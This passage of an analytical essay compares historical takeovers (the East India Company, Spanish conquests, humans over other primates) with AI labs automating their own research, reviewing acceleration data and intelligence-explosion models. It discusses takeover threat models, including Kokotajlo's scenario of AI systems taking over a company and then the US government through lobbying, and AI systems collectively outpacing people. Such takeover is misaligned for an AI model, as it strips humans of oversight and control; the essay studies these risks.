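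It also relied on Indians for most of its manpower and much of its money. British traders in India never numbered more than about 2,000 in this period, and most of the Company's soldiers were Indians under British officers. Bankers in Benares feared the collapse of the state more than they feared British rule, according to a review in Open of a later book by Roy, and merchants moved their capital to the safety of the Company's ports. But Roy warns against treating the bankers' support as the cause of the Company's success. Indian rulers depended on bankers just as much, and lenders tend to favor whichever government looks most likely to survive.

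Access to the sea helped the Company, although the decisive battles took place on land. The Company had its own navy, the Bombay Marine, and the Crown lent it regiments of the British army, usually at the Company's expense. Merchants could ship rice from Bengal to Bombay to feed the Company's troops. Maratha armies relied on slow trains of pack oxen, and several times they were starving by the time a battle began.

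Historians disagree about how much better the Company's army was. The National Army Museum credits its victories over much larger forces to European training and weapons. Peers thinks the British had no clear technological advantage until the middle of the nineteenth century, by which time most of the conquests were over. Mysore and the Marathas hired European officers, and Indian rulers had iron cannon cast under European supervision. The Company also borrowed from India, and Kaushik Roy (2011), in *The hybrid military establishment of the East India Company in South Asia*, argues that it won by combining British methods with Indian soldiers, animals and military traditions.

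Military techniques spread fairly easily, as British textile machines did, but the Company's way of paying for an army was much harder to copy. Indian rulers often rewarded commanders with the right to collect taxes from a piece of land. The longer a war went on, the more of these rights a ruler gave away, and the less money he had for the next campaign. The revenue of the Peshwa, who headed the Marathas, fell from £4 million in 1765 to £2.1 million in 1813. The Company owed nothing to an old class of local commanders, so it could keep the taxes and use them to pay regular soldiers.

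The Company also held better land. In the 1790s Bengal yielded £52 of revenue per square mile, compared with about £33 in the Peshwa's territory in 1800 and £14 in what remained of Mysore after its defeat. Tipu Sultan, Mysore's ruler, came closest to building a similar state. He and his father raised Mysore's revenue from about £0.8 million in 1770 to £2.8 million in 1792, mostly by conquest. He also issued detailed rules to stop local officials from keeping taxes for themselves, but Tirthankar Roy doubts the rules changed much, because Tipu could not remove the officials who had to enforce them. The Company and its allies divided up much of his kingdom in 1799.

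### Capturing wealth and creating it

Money from conquered land paid for the army that conquered more land, so by the end of the eighteenth century the Company had reached something like crossover. In 1795 at least two-thirds of its income came from its own territory, and most of the rest was tribute from dependent rulers. Engelbart's laboratory and the Bell System always supplied a much smaller share of what they needed to keep growing.

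But total revenue hardly grew. Roy roughly estimates the combined revenue of all the states of India at £38 million in 1707, between £22 million and £29 million in 1800, and £34 million in 1853. The Company's share rose from about a third in 1800 to somewhere between 60% and 80% in 1853. Roy's later study, *State capacity and the economic history of colonial India* (2019), finds that the colonial state could raise more money than the states before it but failed to keep increasing this capacity.

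Capture has one advantage over invention in that rivals cannot copy a captured province. Britain kept its mills when Samuel Slater carried the design of a spinning mill to America, but it lost some of its lead. Nobody else could spend Bengal's taxes once the Company had taken them. Each conquest therefore strengthened the Company and weakened a rival, which helps explain how such slow growth could lead to such complete domination. But a conqueror's growth ends when it runs out of things to conquer or meets someone stronger, while invention has no obvious ceiling.

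### How Britain took over the Company

The British government was still more powerful than the Company. A famine struck Bengal in 1769 and 1770, only a few years after the Company gained the right to tax the province. Estimates of the deaths range from one million to ten million, in a region of about 30 million people. The famine reduced the Company's early revenue gains, and by 1772 the Company was short of cash in London and had to ask the government for a loan.

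Parliament attached conditions through the Regulating Act of 1773, which gave the government a say in how the Company ran its Indian territories. The India Act of 1784 put the Company's political and military affairs under a board that included government ministers. Parliament ended the Company's monopoly on trade with India in 1813 and stopped it from trading altogether in 1833, after which it lived on taxes. In 1857 many of its Indian soldiers rebelled, and large numbers of civilians joined them. Britain put down the uprising, and in 1858 the Crown took over the Company's territory and what remained of its armies.

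Britain took about a century to do this, partly because it benefited from the Company's success. At one time a tenth of the government's revenue came from customs duties on the Company's imports. *Company-state at home* (Hutkova, Dal Bó and colleagues, 2025) argues that the Company was part of Britain's system for raising money. Men who had grown rich in India also bought seats in Parliament.

Political control did not stop the conquests, either. For at least 30 years after Plassey, mainstream British politicians condemned wars of expansion as bad for a trading company. But London was months away by ship, and officers in India could gain promotion and prize money from a war. Peers adds that officials there saw themselves as a besieged garrison and kept finding new threats. The British government could decide who owned the Company's empire long before it could reliably control its size.

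This history bears on a disagreement about AI companies. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo says that small entities commonly gain control of large ones. He imagines an AI company taking over the US government through lobbying and activism boosted by its technology, rather than by fighting it, probably after AI systems have already taken over the company. The East India Company did something similar in Bengal, where it ruled through a Nawab it had installed and then through rights granted by an emperor. It also gained influence in Parliament but failed to take control there, and it relied on Parliament to renew its charter and on the government for regiments and loans. Christiano expected that someone would seize a dominant firm's assets by force. This describes the end of the Company quite well, although by then it had been looting for about a hundred years.

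### The Portuguese and the Spanish

Kokotajlo has also used three earlier conquests as precedents for a takeover by AI. By 1513 the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque had seized a string of important ports around the Indian Ocean, usually with about a thousand European soldiers. Hernán Cortés set out for Mexico with 600 men, 16 horses and ten cannon, according to Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest in the New World*. Francisco Pizarro had 168 men and 67 horses in Peru when he captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa, with an Inca army of some 40,000 nearby. Kokotajlo concludes that a small group with modest advantages in technology and experience can defeat a society thousands of times its size.

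The main objection is that these conquests owed much to disease. Smallpox may have killed between 60% and 90% of the Incas within a few years. It had killed an emperor and his heir before Pizarro arrived, which set off a civil war between two of the emperor's surviving sons. In Mexico, an epidemic spread through the Aztec capital in 1521, and Macmillan's textbook attributes the city's fall as much to the epidemic as to Spanish arms and strategy.

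Kokotajlo replied that even if disease had killed 90% of the Aztecs and Incas, the survivors would have outnumbered the Spanish many times over. His critic answered that a society losing nine-tenths of its people loses far more than nine-tenths of its strength, because its chain of command and food supply also collapse. They also disagreed about Africa, most of which Europeans did not conquer until the late nineteenth century. The critic took this as evidence that European technology was not enough to conquer people who had resistance to the same diseases. Kokotajlo thought it could support his own view if African diseases had kept the Europeans out.

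Albuquerque's victories are harder to explain by disease, since the people he attacked had long been exposed to the same illnesses as Europeans. But he took ports and did not try to rule the large states inland. The East India Company is better evidence for Kokotajlo on this point, because it conquered large states without the help of a comparable epidemic.

Local allies are a bigger problem for his argument. Most of the people who fought on Cortés's side were native enemies of the Aztecs, and Pizarro also found allies in Peru. Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest of the Aztec and Inca Empires* reports that historians point to a combination of causes, including divisions within both empires and Spanish guns, horses and daring. In India, too, most of the soldiers who defeated Indian states were Indian. Comparing a few hundred or a few thousand Europeans with millions of opponents therefore greatly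 exaggerates what the Europeans could do alone. But the conquests do show how much a small group can gain when a society is divided and enough of its members expect to benefit from helping the newcomers.

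## The human species among the primates

Yudkowsky's favorite precedent is the human takeover from other primates, who could copy almost nothing that humans did. The East India Company's rivals, by contrast, could hire European officers and have cannon cast in the European way. Humans and chimpanzees had the same ancestors about seven million years ago. There are now more than eight billion people and a few hundred thousand chimpanzees, whose survival depends largely on people's decisions. A fairly small difference between brains led to this enormous difference in power, so Yudkowsky expects that a fairly small improvement in AI could also have enormous effects.

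### Brains tripled in size

A chimpanzee's brain has a volume of about 400 cubic centimeters. *Australopithecus*, an upright African ape that lived roughly four to two million years ago, had a brain of about 450. *Homo erectus*, which appeared nearly two million years ago, averaged around 900, and modern humans, who appeared about 300,000 years ago, average about 1,350. Brain volume therefore tripled in about three million years.

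Yudkowsky argues that this growth would have slowed if intelligence had become much harder to improve. He reads the record of skulls, throats and tools as steady or slightly accelerating progress.

He also argues from energy use. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy, which the body could otherwise use for its immune system, for example. Suppose a mutation lets the brain do the same thinking with 19%. If more thinking had little benefit, the species would evolve a smaller brain that thought as well as before. Human ancestors evolved larger brains instead, so better-designed brains apparently made extra brain tissue more valuable, much as cheaper lighting can lead people to spend more on light.

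The mathematics of evolution also limits how far the returns to improving the brain can have fallen. If a mutation multiplies its carriers' reproductive success by 1 + *s*, it has a chance of about 2*s* of spreading through the whole population, which takes about 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations in a population of *N*. In a population of 500,000, a mutation with a 3% advantage has a 6% chance of spreading and takes about 875 generations. With a 0.3% advantage, the chance falls to 0.6% and the time rises to about 8,750 generations. If each improvement to the brain had been worth much less than the one before, the brain's evolution would soon have almost stopped.

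The argument depends on how strongly natural selection favored intelligence at each stage, which nobody knows. In the 2008 debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky assumed that this pressure was roughly steady and that one improvement opened the way to the next. Understanding others might have led to language, for example, and language to politics, which rewarded cleverness even more. By 2013 he accepted that the pressure had almost certainly increased, because the more hominids did with their brains, the more their success depended on intelligence. In that case, constant returns would be enough to explain the slight acceleration.

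If returns are constant, an AI system that does all of its own improving grows exponentially, but we can't infer the rate from fossils. Yudkowsky thinks it would be high, because an AI can immediately use each improvement to look for the next, whereas *Homo erectus* could not redesign its own genes.

### The first replicators

Yudkowsky's other example is the origin of life, which he calls the first world takeover. Before it, nothing in the universe built on earlier successes. A star that burned for an unusually long time did not make the next star burn longer. Then a molecule, or a group of molecules, began to make copies of itself. Some copies contained errors, and a few of these errors produced better copiers, which multiplied and made errors of their own. All known life descends from these replicators. Yudkowsky points out that all the copies of the first replicator probably weighed less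 than a single mountain, so the effect they would have could not be predicted from their size.

Hanson agreed with this history. In his exchange with Yudkowsky, he even cited the origin of life as an extremely unequal contest, since our form of life seems to have eliminated every trace of any other. He contrasted it with farming and industry, whose pioneers gained a much smaller advantage because information by then leaked much more easily.

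The first replicator is a poor model for one AI project among several. It had no competitors, because nothing else was copying itself, whereas an AI project competes with others that have the same aim. The original molecule did not stay dominant, either. Its descendants split into millions of competing species, and Yudkowsky himself says that evolution, rather than that particular molecule, took over the world.

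### Hanson's reply: culture made the difference

Something other than brain size seems to have mattered in human evolution. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* points out that the number of neurons roughly quadrupled between rhesus monkeys and chimpanzees, and again between chimpanzees and humans, but only the second increase led to mathematics and spaceships.

Hanson thinks the crucial change was culture, the ability to accumulate knowledge by learning from others. After debating Yudkowsky again in 2011, he argued that culture brings only minor benefits until a species has enough to support it. Humans had language, free hands and wide territories, while chimpanzees had a little culture but not enough. In his 2019 interview with AI Impacts, he said that research on human uniqueness points to several modest improvements in the brain but no clear difference in its basic design.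 Evidence of an important difference in design could change his view of AI.

Richard Ngo's *Continuing the takeoffs debate* shows how a modest improvement in how accurately people copy skills could have a large effect. If each learner has a 90% chance of copying a skill correctly, it takes ten attempts on average before somebody gets it wrong. At 95%, it takes 20. Halving the error rate doubles how long knowledge survives, which gives people more time to add to it. One commenter objected that some skills are much easier to teach than others. A species might therefore become able to preserve and build on skills one at a time, which would make the overall change more gradual.

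If Hanson is right, much of the human advantage came from a change that can happen only once. *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, by the AI researcher Quintin Pope, uses a similar account to argue against expecting AI to leap ahead suddenly as humans did. Pope argues that individual brains improved smoothly, but that this mattered little until people could pass on what they had learned. AI has no such barrier left, since language models start with a large part of what people have written down.

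Yudkowsky answers that humans may have only just crossed the threshold. People pass on knowledge slowly, through speech and years of school, while AI systems might copy whole skills from one to another or run thousands of copies of an Einstein who share their thoughts. But he concedes that going from no shared knowledge to a little could matter more than all later improvements in sharing. He also doubts that culture alone explains the gap between humans and chimpanzees, because he thinks chimpanzees would probably never understand linear algebra even if they could transfer skills directly between their brains.

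Brains and culture evolved together, so it is hard to settle how much of the credit belongs to each. *We don't understand what happened with culture enough* notes that culture has shaped human genetic evolution for around ten thousand generations. Human children, for example, are unusually good at absorbing knowledge, but this ability could be a result of culture rather than what started it.

### Christiano's reply: evolution was not aiming for technology

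Christiano's *Takeoff speeds* (2018) gives a different reason to expect AI to progress more smoothly. Evolution did not select chimpanzees' ancestors for inventing technology or doing science. It can't plan ahead, and it acts mostly on individuals, who may gain little from teaching others even if the group gains a lot. Simple changes that would have made apes much better at accumulating knowledge could therefore go unused for millions of years. Once those abilities began to help individuals survive, evolution improved them quickly.

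AI developers, by contrast, are already trying to make their systems useful. If they knew of a simple change that would make a product ten times better, they would make it at once. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* compares evolution to a company that designs brilliant products but has forgotten to set up a sales department. Sales rise from almost nothing to millions once it sets one up, but few companies forget to do so in the first place.

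Yudkowsky answers that evolution did not select humans for nuclear engineering either. Brains that evolved to chip hand axes and outwit other people could also build reactors. He takes this as evidence that a small change in design can bring a very wide range of abilities at once. But he accepts that progress should look at least somewhat different when developers deliberately aim for general ability.

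Ngo split Christiano's reply into two claims. He gave roughly a 50% chance that some simple changes would make chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture. He gave only about a 30% chance that developers would continually pursue every simple and powerful change to their AI systems, because he expects them to spend long periods looking in the wrong direction. A commenter calculated that if Christiano needs both claims, he has only about a 15% chance of being right. But Ngo moved only slightly toward expecting a very fast takeoff, because he was unsure that these were the right questions.

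Another commenter argued that Christiano doesn't need the second claim, because it is enough that developers choose systems for their usefulness, even if clumsily, whereas evolution was choosing for something else. This seems right, and it weakens the human precedent considerably. But developers can't choose an improvement nobody has thought of, so a new idea could still bring a sudden gain.

### A slow victory with many winners

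Humans surpassed the other primates as a whole species, not as a single person or tribe. Human groups fought, traded and learned from each other, and when one group improved its tools, its neighbors could copy them. The human precedent therefore shows that one kind of mind can far surpass another, but not that one project can far surpass others of the same kind.

The closest rivals of modern humans were Neanderthals, not chimpanzees. Neanderthals made tools, had brains at least as large as ours, and sometimes had children with modern humans. They still died out about 40,000 years ago. If modern humans outcompeted them, even a similar rival can lose completely, which would support Yudkowsky's case. But climate and the Neanderthals' small populations may also have played a part, and the modern humans who replaced them belonged to many separate groups.

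The process was also extremely slow. A tripling of brain size in three million years works out to about a thousandth of a percent per generation. Modern humans then foraged for nearly all of their 300,000 years and began farming only about 12,000 years ago. Hanson adds that whatever first set humans apart made the number of them the world could support grow faster, but did not immediately raise it.

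Human evolution may count as fast by the slow standards of evolution. It took seven million years, about 1.4% of the roughly 500 million years since animals diversified in the Cambrian period. The same fraction of the history of AI since the 1950s is about one year. The essay that makes this comparison calls it very forced, and the choice of starting points is arbitrary.

Natural selection also made all the genetic improvements, so human brains never reached crossover. Cultural knowledge did help people discover more, but no single group controlled it.

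### Rivals that could not copy

Hanson and Yudkowsky agree that humans pulled so far ahead of other primates partly because different species can hardly ever exchange genes, so a useful change in human brains could spread only as humans did. Yudkowsky accepts that humans would not have pulled ahead if the other primates had also acquired the new genes. Chimpanzees also couldn't learn much of human culture or make themselves useful enough to share in its gains.

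This matters more than the other differences because a leader can win slowly if its rivals cannot copy it. Suppose it makes ten advances a year. If rivals take two years to copy each one, its lead levels off at about 20 advances. If they can never copy them and make none of their own, the lead reaches 200 after 20 years and keeps growing. Human ancestors could therefore win at a growth rate of only a thousandth of a percent per generation. British industry grew far faster than that but still lost its lead, because other countries could build the same machines.

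Rivals that can copy the leader's advances may still lose if the leader speeds up enough. If the leader makes 1,000 advances a year, rivals that take two years to copy each one will be about 2,000 advances behind, which might be decisive. One AI project could therefore take over either by making its advances very hard to copy or by advancing so quickly that rivals copy it too late.

AI projects today have no barrier between them like the one between species. They use similar chips and methods, and their staff can change employers. One laboratory's computers can run another's program, whereas a chimpanzee can't acquire a human brain. Secrecy is the nearest equivalent, but it is much weaker because a rival can steal a secret or make the same discovery independently.

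In the 2011 debate, Hanson said that ideas leak in every industry. Yudkowsky answered that an organization can keep secrets if it spends enough, citing the US National Security Agency. Hanson still expected most leads to be small, because a team might have 30 insights that others lack but would probably be missing 30 of theirs. He granted that if only one insight mattered, a single team would be more likely to have it to itself for a while. The first design for a far more capable AI might be such an insight, but the team's lead would last only until somebody else found or stole the design, unless the team had already used it to get too far ahead to catch.

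The barrier between AI and people is much more like the one between species. When Hanson asked what would stop innovations from spreading, Yudkowsky pointed out that a person cannot simply adopt a better algorithm for the cortex or faster neurons. Hanson then asked why other AI systems wouldn't adopt them, which Yudkowsky's example doesn't answer. Yudkowsky thought AI systems were unlikely to share their improvements widely, but he argued that people would be left behind even if they did. Human evolution is therefore a better precedent for AI systems collectively overtaking people than for one project overtaking all the others. The comparison is still imperfect, because people design and train AI systems, and chimpanzees had no such influence over humans.

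## AI systems doing AI research: how close is crossover?

AI models help with far more of their makers' work than the search engine does in Grace's Google example. OpenAI and Anthropic are frontier laboratories, companies that train AI models that are among the most capable of their time. Their staff use their current models to write code, run experiments and analyze results for the next ones. The best public evidence suggests that AI contributed roughly two-fifths of Anthropic's progress by late 2026. That would put the company near crossover, but the figure is very uncertain, and people still choose what to work on.

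### What OpenAI's agents can do

An agent is an AI model that works through a task step by step, using tools such as a code editor. According to OpenAI's report *Research acceleration* (September 2026), the company's agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day its research staff worked in mid-August 2026. Before June, the agents' total running time was less than the staff's working time. Running time doesn't measure output, though, because an agent can run all day without finishing anything.

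For the same report, OpenAI used an AI system to judge whether agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. It grouped the tasks by how long they would have taken a person and left out those with uncertain outcomes. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but a person had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

OpenAI's November update, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, estimates how often agents finish a task without help. Between March and October, the share rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly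 half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives figures for broader categories, ranging from 69% for communication to 43% for building research infrastructure, with analysis at 58%. It adds that agents still struggle to plan experiments, and that work that seems finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to fix.

Researchers choose which tasks to give agents, so those tasks are probably easier for agents than research work in general. High-level planning, for instance, made up a tiny part of what OpenAI's agents produced.

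### Why half the tasks is not twice the speed

Suppose researchers give agents 100 tasks that would each take a person three hours, and the agents complete 46. Somebody has to explain each task and check the result. If that takes half an hour per task, it adds up to 50 hours, and doing the 54 failed tasks by hand takes another 162. The total is 212 hours instead of 300, a speedup of 1.4, compared with 1.85 if explaining and checking took no time. If tasks like these make up only half of the researchers' work, the overall speedup is 1.17. The laboratory may gain even less if its researchers have to wait for chips to run their experiments.

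The share of tasks completed can also understate the gain. Agents can do work that nobody would have had time for, such as trying 20 versions of an idea instead of two, and they can run overnight. So a high or low success rate is weak evidence about overall speed. OpenAI similarly says that the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of its researchers' time and limit progress.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures a model's ability by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's November report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), found that the horizon on mostly software tasks was doubling about every 3.6 months. Publicly available models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, but did much worse on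 some tasks that call for judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

METR's estimate of how fast AI time horizons are growing is more reliable than its estimates of the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* to allow for uncertainty about how long people take on the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. The writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks favor tidy tasks that a computer can grade. He points out that from June to October, the length of the real research tasks that OpenAI's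 agents complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly than METR's trend would predict.

### How much faster is research overall?

METR has also tried to measure how fast a whole laboratory is progressing. From August to October 2026 it examined Anthropic's internal data, including results from unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 staff. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure was 1.3 or 3 times. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes the report at length.

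The main published evidence is an index that combines scores on many benchmarks. Since October 2025 it had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the processing power used to train models, was not the cause. It roughly guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

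There are good reasons to treat the reported acceleration with caution. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential material, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgment. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the acceleration may apply only to well-specified tasks, not messier ones. Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster.

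Anthropic's staff report much larger gains. In informal polls, users of its best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR considered the polls very weak evidence. In May, it had already criticized Anthropic for relying on a staff survey in an earlier risk report, partly because people are bad at estimating such gains (METR, 2026). Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that a typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but adds that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

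The staff could still be right about part of their work. If AI made 55% of the laboratory's work 12 times as fast and didn't speed up the rest, the whole laboratory would move about twice as fast. Even if AI made that 55% instantaneous, the laboratory would move only 2.2 times as fast.

METR's estimates allow a rough answer to Grace's question. If Anthropic now makes two units of progress in the time it once took to make one, and AI accounts for 80% of the extra unit, then AI accounts for 0.8 of every two units, or 40%. The share is 18% at METR's lower figure of 1.3 times the old pace, and 53%, just past crossover, at its upper figure of three times. Google's share in Grace's example was about 0.05%.

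This calculation estimates how much progress would disappear without AI. The same calculation for Anthropic's staff, or for the chips it gets from other companies, would also give a large share, and the shares would add up to more than 100%. So a laboratory could pass crossover by this measure and still depend completely on outside suppliers.

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, tracks how well the company's models predict text, which he considers the best guide to progress. Their predictions improved much faster in 2026. OpenAI attributes this mainly to long-term research and investment in compute, and only partly to automation, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*.

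### Will the gains grow or shrink?

Whether growth runs away after crossover depends on how much each improvement helps with the next. The philosopher Toby Ord sets out the usual way of modeling this in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). The model comes from the economist Charles Jones, who used it for technology in general:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1 − β)

Here *A* is the efficiency of AI, or how much work a laboratory gets out of a given amount of compute, and dA/dt is how fast *A* improves. *L* is the amount of research labor and δ is a constant. The exponent λ is at most one, because researchers duplicate each other's work. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers make progress only twice as fast. The exponent β is above zero when ideas get harder to find as *A* rises.

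Now suppose AI does all the research. The amount of labor then equals the laboratory's compute multiplied by *A*, since more efficient AI systems do more work on the same chips. If compute stays fixed, the equation becomes:

dA/dt = kA^r, where r = 1 + λ − β

*r* is above one if the benefit of extra AI labor (λ) outweighs the rising difficulty of research (β). Each doubling of *A* takes 2^(1 − r) times as long as the one before.

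Suppose λ is 0.5 and β is 1, so that *r* is 0.5. If *A* starts at 1 and initially grows at a rate of one unit a year, its first three doublings take 10, 14 and 20 months. AI is improving itself the whole time, but each doubling takes longer. If λ is instead 0.8 and β is 0.3, *r* is 1.5. The first three doublings then take 7, 5 and 3.5 months, and infinitely many would fit into two years.

| Efficiency reached | Years if r = 0.5 | Years if r = 1 | Years if r = 1.5 |
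|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.59 |
| 4 times | 2.00 | 1.39 | 1.00 |
| 16 times | 6.00 | 2.77 | 1.50 |
| 1,024 times | 62.00 | 6.93 | 1.94 |

The history of chips suggests that *r* could be above one. Research effort on chips rose 18-fold, or about four doublings, while chip power doubled about 22 times. In Jones's model, that makes β about a fifth of λ. If the number of researchers had grown as fast as chip power, progress would have sped up instead of staying steady. But AI software may not behave like chips, and the calculation assumes that AI can do all the research and that nothing else is in short supply.

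### Why a vertical asymptote needs ever shorter cycles

In the last column of the table, *A* becomes infinite after two years, which mathematicians call a vertical asymptote. Ord doubts that anyone in the field literally expects this. He also shows that an asymptote is harder to produce than the equation suggests.

The equation treats improvement as continuous, as if each gain immediately helped with the next. In practice, a laboratory has to find an improvement, build it into a new model and put that model to work. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time. If it never falls below some minimum, only a finite number of cycles fit into any finite period. Each cycle adds a finite amount, so *A* stays finite however large the gains become. Efficiency might still grow faster than any exponential, but it would not have a vertical asymptote.

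Ord proves that an asymptote requires the total length of all future cycles to be finite and the total improvement to be unlimited. The cycles therefore have to approach zero length, and quickly enough. If the first takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, all of them fit into two years. If the second instead takes half a year, the third a third of a year and the fourth a quarter, they approach zero too slowly, and their total length grows without limit. If the cycles shrink fast enough, each improvement can be the same size as the last.

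An agent might improve the software around a model in seconds, but Ord expects such gains to run out soon if the model itself stays the same. Finding a better way to train a model takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chipmaking machines could take decades. AI might shorten all of these improvement cycles, but they would probably still take some time.

Even so, growth can become extremely fast. Suppose each cycle doubles *A*, the first takes 12 months, and each later one takes half as long as the one before, down to a minimum of one month. *A* would reach 16 times its starting level after 22.5 months and then double every month, growing 4,096-fold in a year. Ord expects growth to speed up in roughly this way, settle into a fast exponential, and then level off as the system approaches some limit. He adds that even a one-time tenfold speedup in research would bring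 a decade of progress every year and many of the same dangers.

Ord also warns that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion. Monthly growth of 10%, then 20%, then 30% would not lead to an asymptote if the pattern continued, though it might look like the start of one. METR's time horizon could become infinite without superintelligence, since an infinite horizon would only mean that a model never failed at the kinds of task in METR's tests. Ord suggests that governments could require laboratories to report their generation times.

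### Do more AI researchers help if chips are scarce?

Automated AI research uses chips both to run the AI researchers and to run their experiments. A laboratory that makes its AI more efficient can run more researchers on the same chips, but testing their ideas may still take as much compute as before.

In economics, the elasticity of substitution measures how well one input can replace another. Suppose a laboratory starts with a balanced mix of researchers and experimental compute, then gets 100 times as many researchers but no more compute. With an elasticity of 2, it does about 30 times as much effective research, because the extra researchers can choose and design experiments more carefully. With an elasticity of 0.5, it does only about twice as much, and even an unlimited number of researchers would not get it past double.

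Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out what this means for growth when compute is fixed. If the elasticity is above one, an explosion happens whenever *r* is also above one, and they call the evidence on whether *r* is that high mixed. If the elasticity is below one, scarce compute eventually cancels the benefit of more AI labor, and an explosion requires ideas to get easier to find as AI improves. They consider this fairly implausible, since a constant number of human researchers could then have caused an explosion too.

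To estimate the elasticity, Whitfill and Wu collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They looked at how each company's research compute per employee changed as the price of compute changed relative to wages. Their first model gave an elasticity of 2.58, which would make compute and researchers easy to substitute for each other.

Instead of raw compute, their second model counts experiments close to the size of the company's largest models. It gave an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

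The estimates conflict because raw compute became much cheaper relative to wages while large experiments became more expensive. As the price of compute fell, companies bought far more of it per employee, which looks as if they were substituting compute for labor. But their models were growing so fast that the cost of a large experiment rose faster than wages, and the companies still spent a growing share of their research budgets on compute, which looks as if they could not do without it. Which estimate is right therefore depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments.

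The data cannot settle this. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct figures for most companies' research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption is especially bad for the second model, because it implies that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed. The first model has better data, but if it were correct, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed its result so much.

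More recently, METR saw no sign that a shortage of compute for experiments would stop further progress at Anthropic within a year, but it was not confident, and its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times. At OpenAI, the number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August 2026, although the company's compute had also grown. OpenAI asked researchers what they would give up to keep their best coding agents for three months. The median answers were 30% of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff, which suggests they found compute harder to spare than staff.

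### Workers that a company can copy

AI labor mostly removes the limit that Penrose described, the time it takes experienced managers to train new ones. Once a laboratory has trained a model that can do a job, it can start another copy with the same skills as soon as it has the chips. If researchers halve the compute that each copy needs, the laboratory can run twice as many on the same chips.

AI workers may also be easier to coordinate. Thousands of copies can read the same records, and a manager can change the instructions for all of them at once. If AI made management cheaper, a firm could grow larger before it reached the limit Coase described.

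For now, Penrose's limit still applies in a new form. OpenAI's researchers set goals for their agents, correct them partway through and check what they produce, so they have in effect become managers. An experienced researcher can start 50 agents in a minute but can't check their work that quickly. The limit will matter much less if agents learn to supervise other agents reliably.

Copying a model does not ease the other limits. Copies may take similar approaches and make the same mistakes, so adding them could bring less variety than hiring different people. Ideas may keep getting harder to find, and rivals can still copy the company's discoveries. The company also needs chips and electricity, most of which it buys from others.

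### What AI researchers expect

Severin Field, Raymond Douglas and David Krueger interviewed 25 leading AI researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). The group included people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and several American universities. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Researchers at frontier laboratories took the idea of explosive growth more seriously than academics did. Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly keep the systems best at coding and research for themselves.

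Such a small, hand-picked group can't represent the whole field, and the interviews took place before most of the acceleration that METR measured at Anthropic. Some well-informed people underestimated that acceleration. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected a substantial speedup, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026.

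Forecasts have since moved earlier. Mowshowitz cites the writer Benjamin Todd, who extrapolates from Anthropic's data that the company's AI will lead its research by mid-2027 and could do nearly all of it by the end of that year. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Both timelines assume that AI will improve at the remaining work, such as choosing research directions, about as fast as it has improved at coding.

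### A faster race is not a longer lead

These measurements and models all concern the speed of progress, but a laboratory gets ahead only if it speeds up more than its rivals. OpenAI and Anthropic both use agents throughout their research. Suppose one laboratory is six months ahead of another and AI then doubles the pace of both. The follower is still behind by the same number of advances, but it now needs only three months to reach the leader's present position. If only the leader's pace doubled, its lead after a year would grow from six months of progress at the old pace to 18 months.

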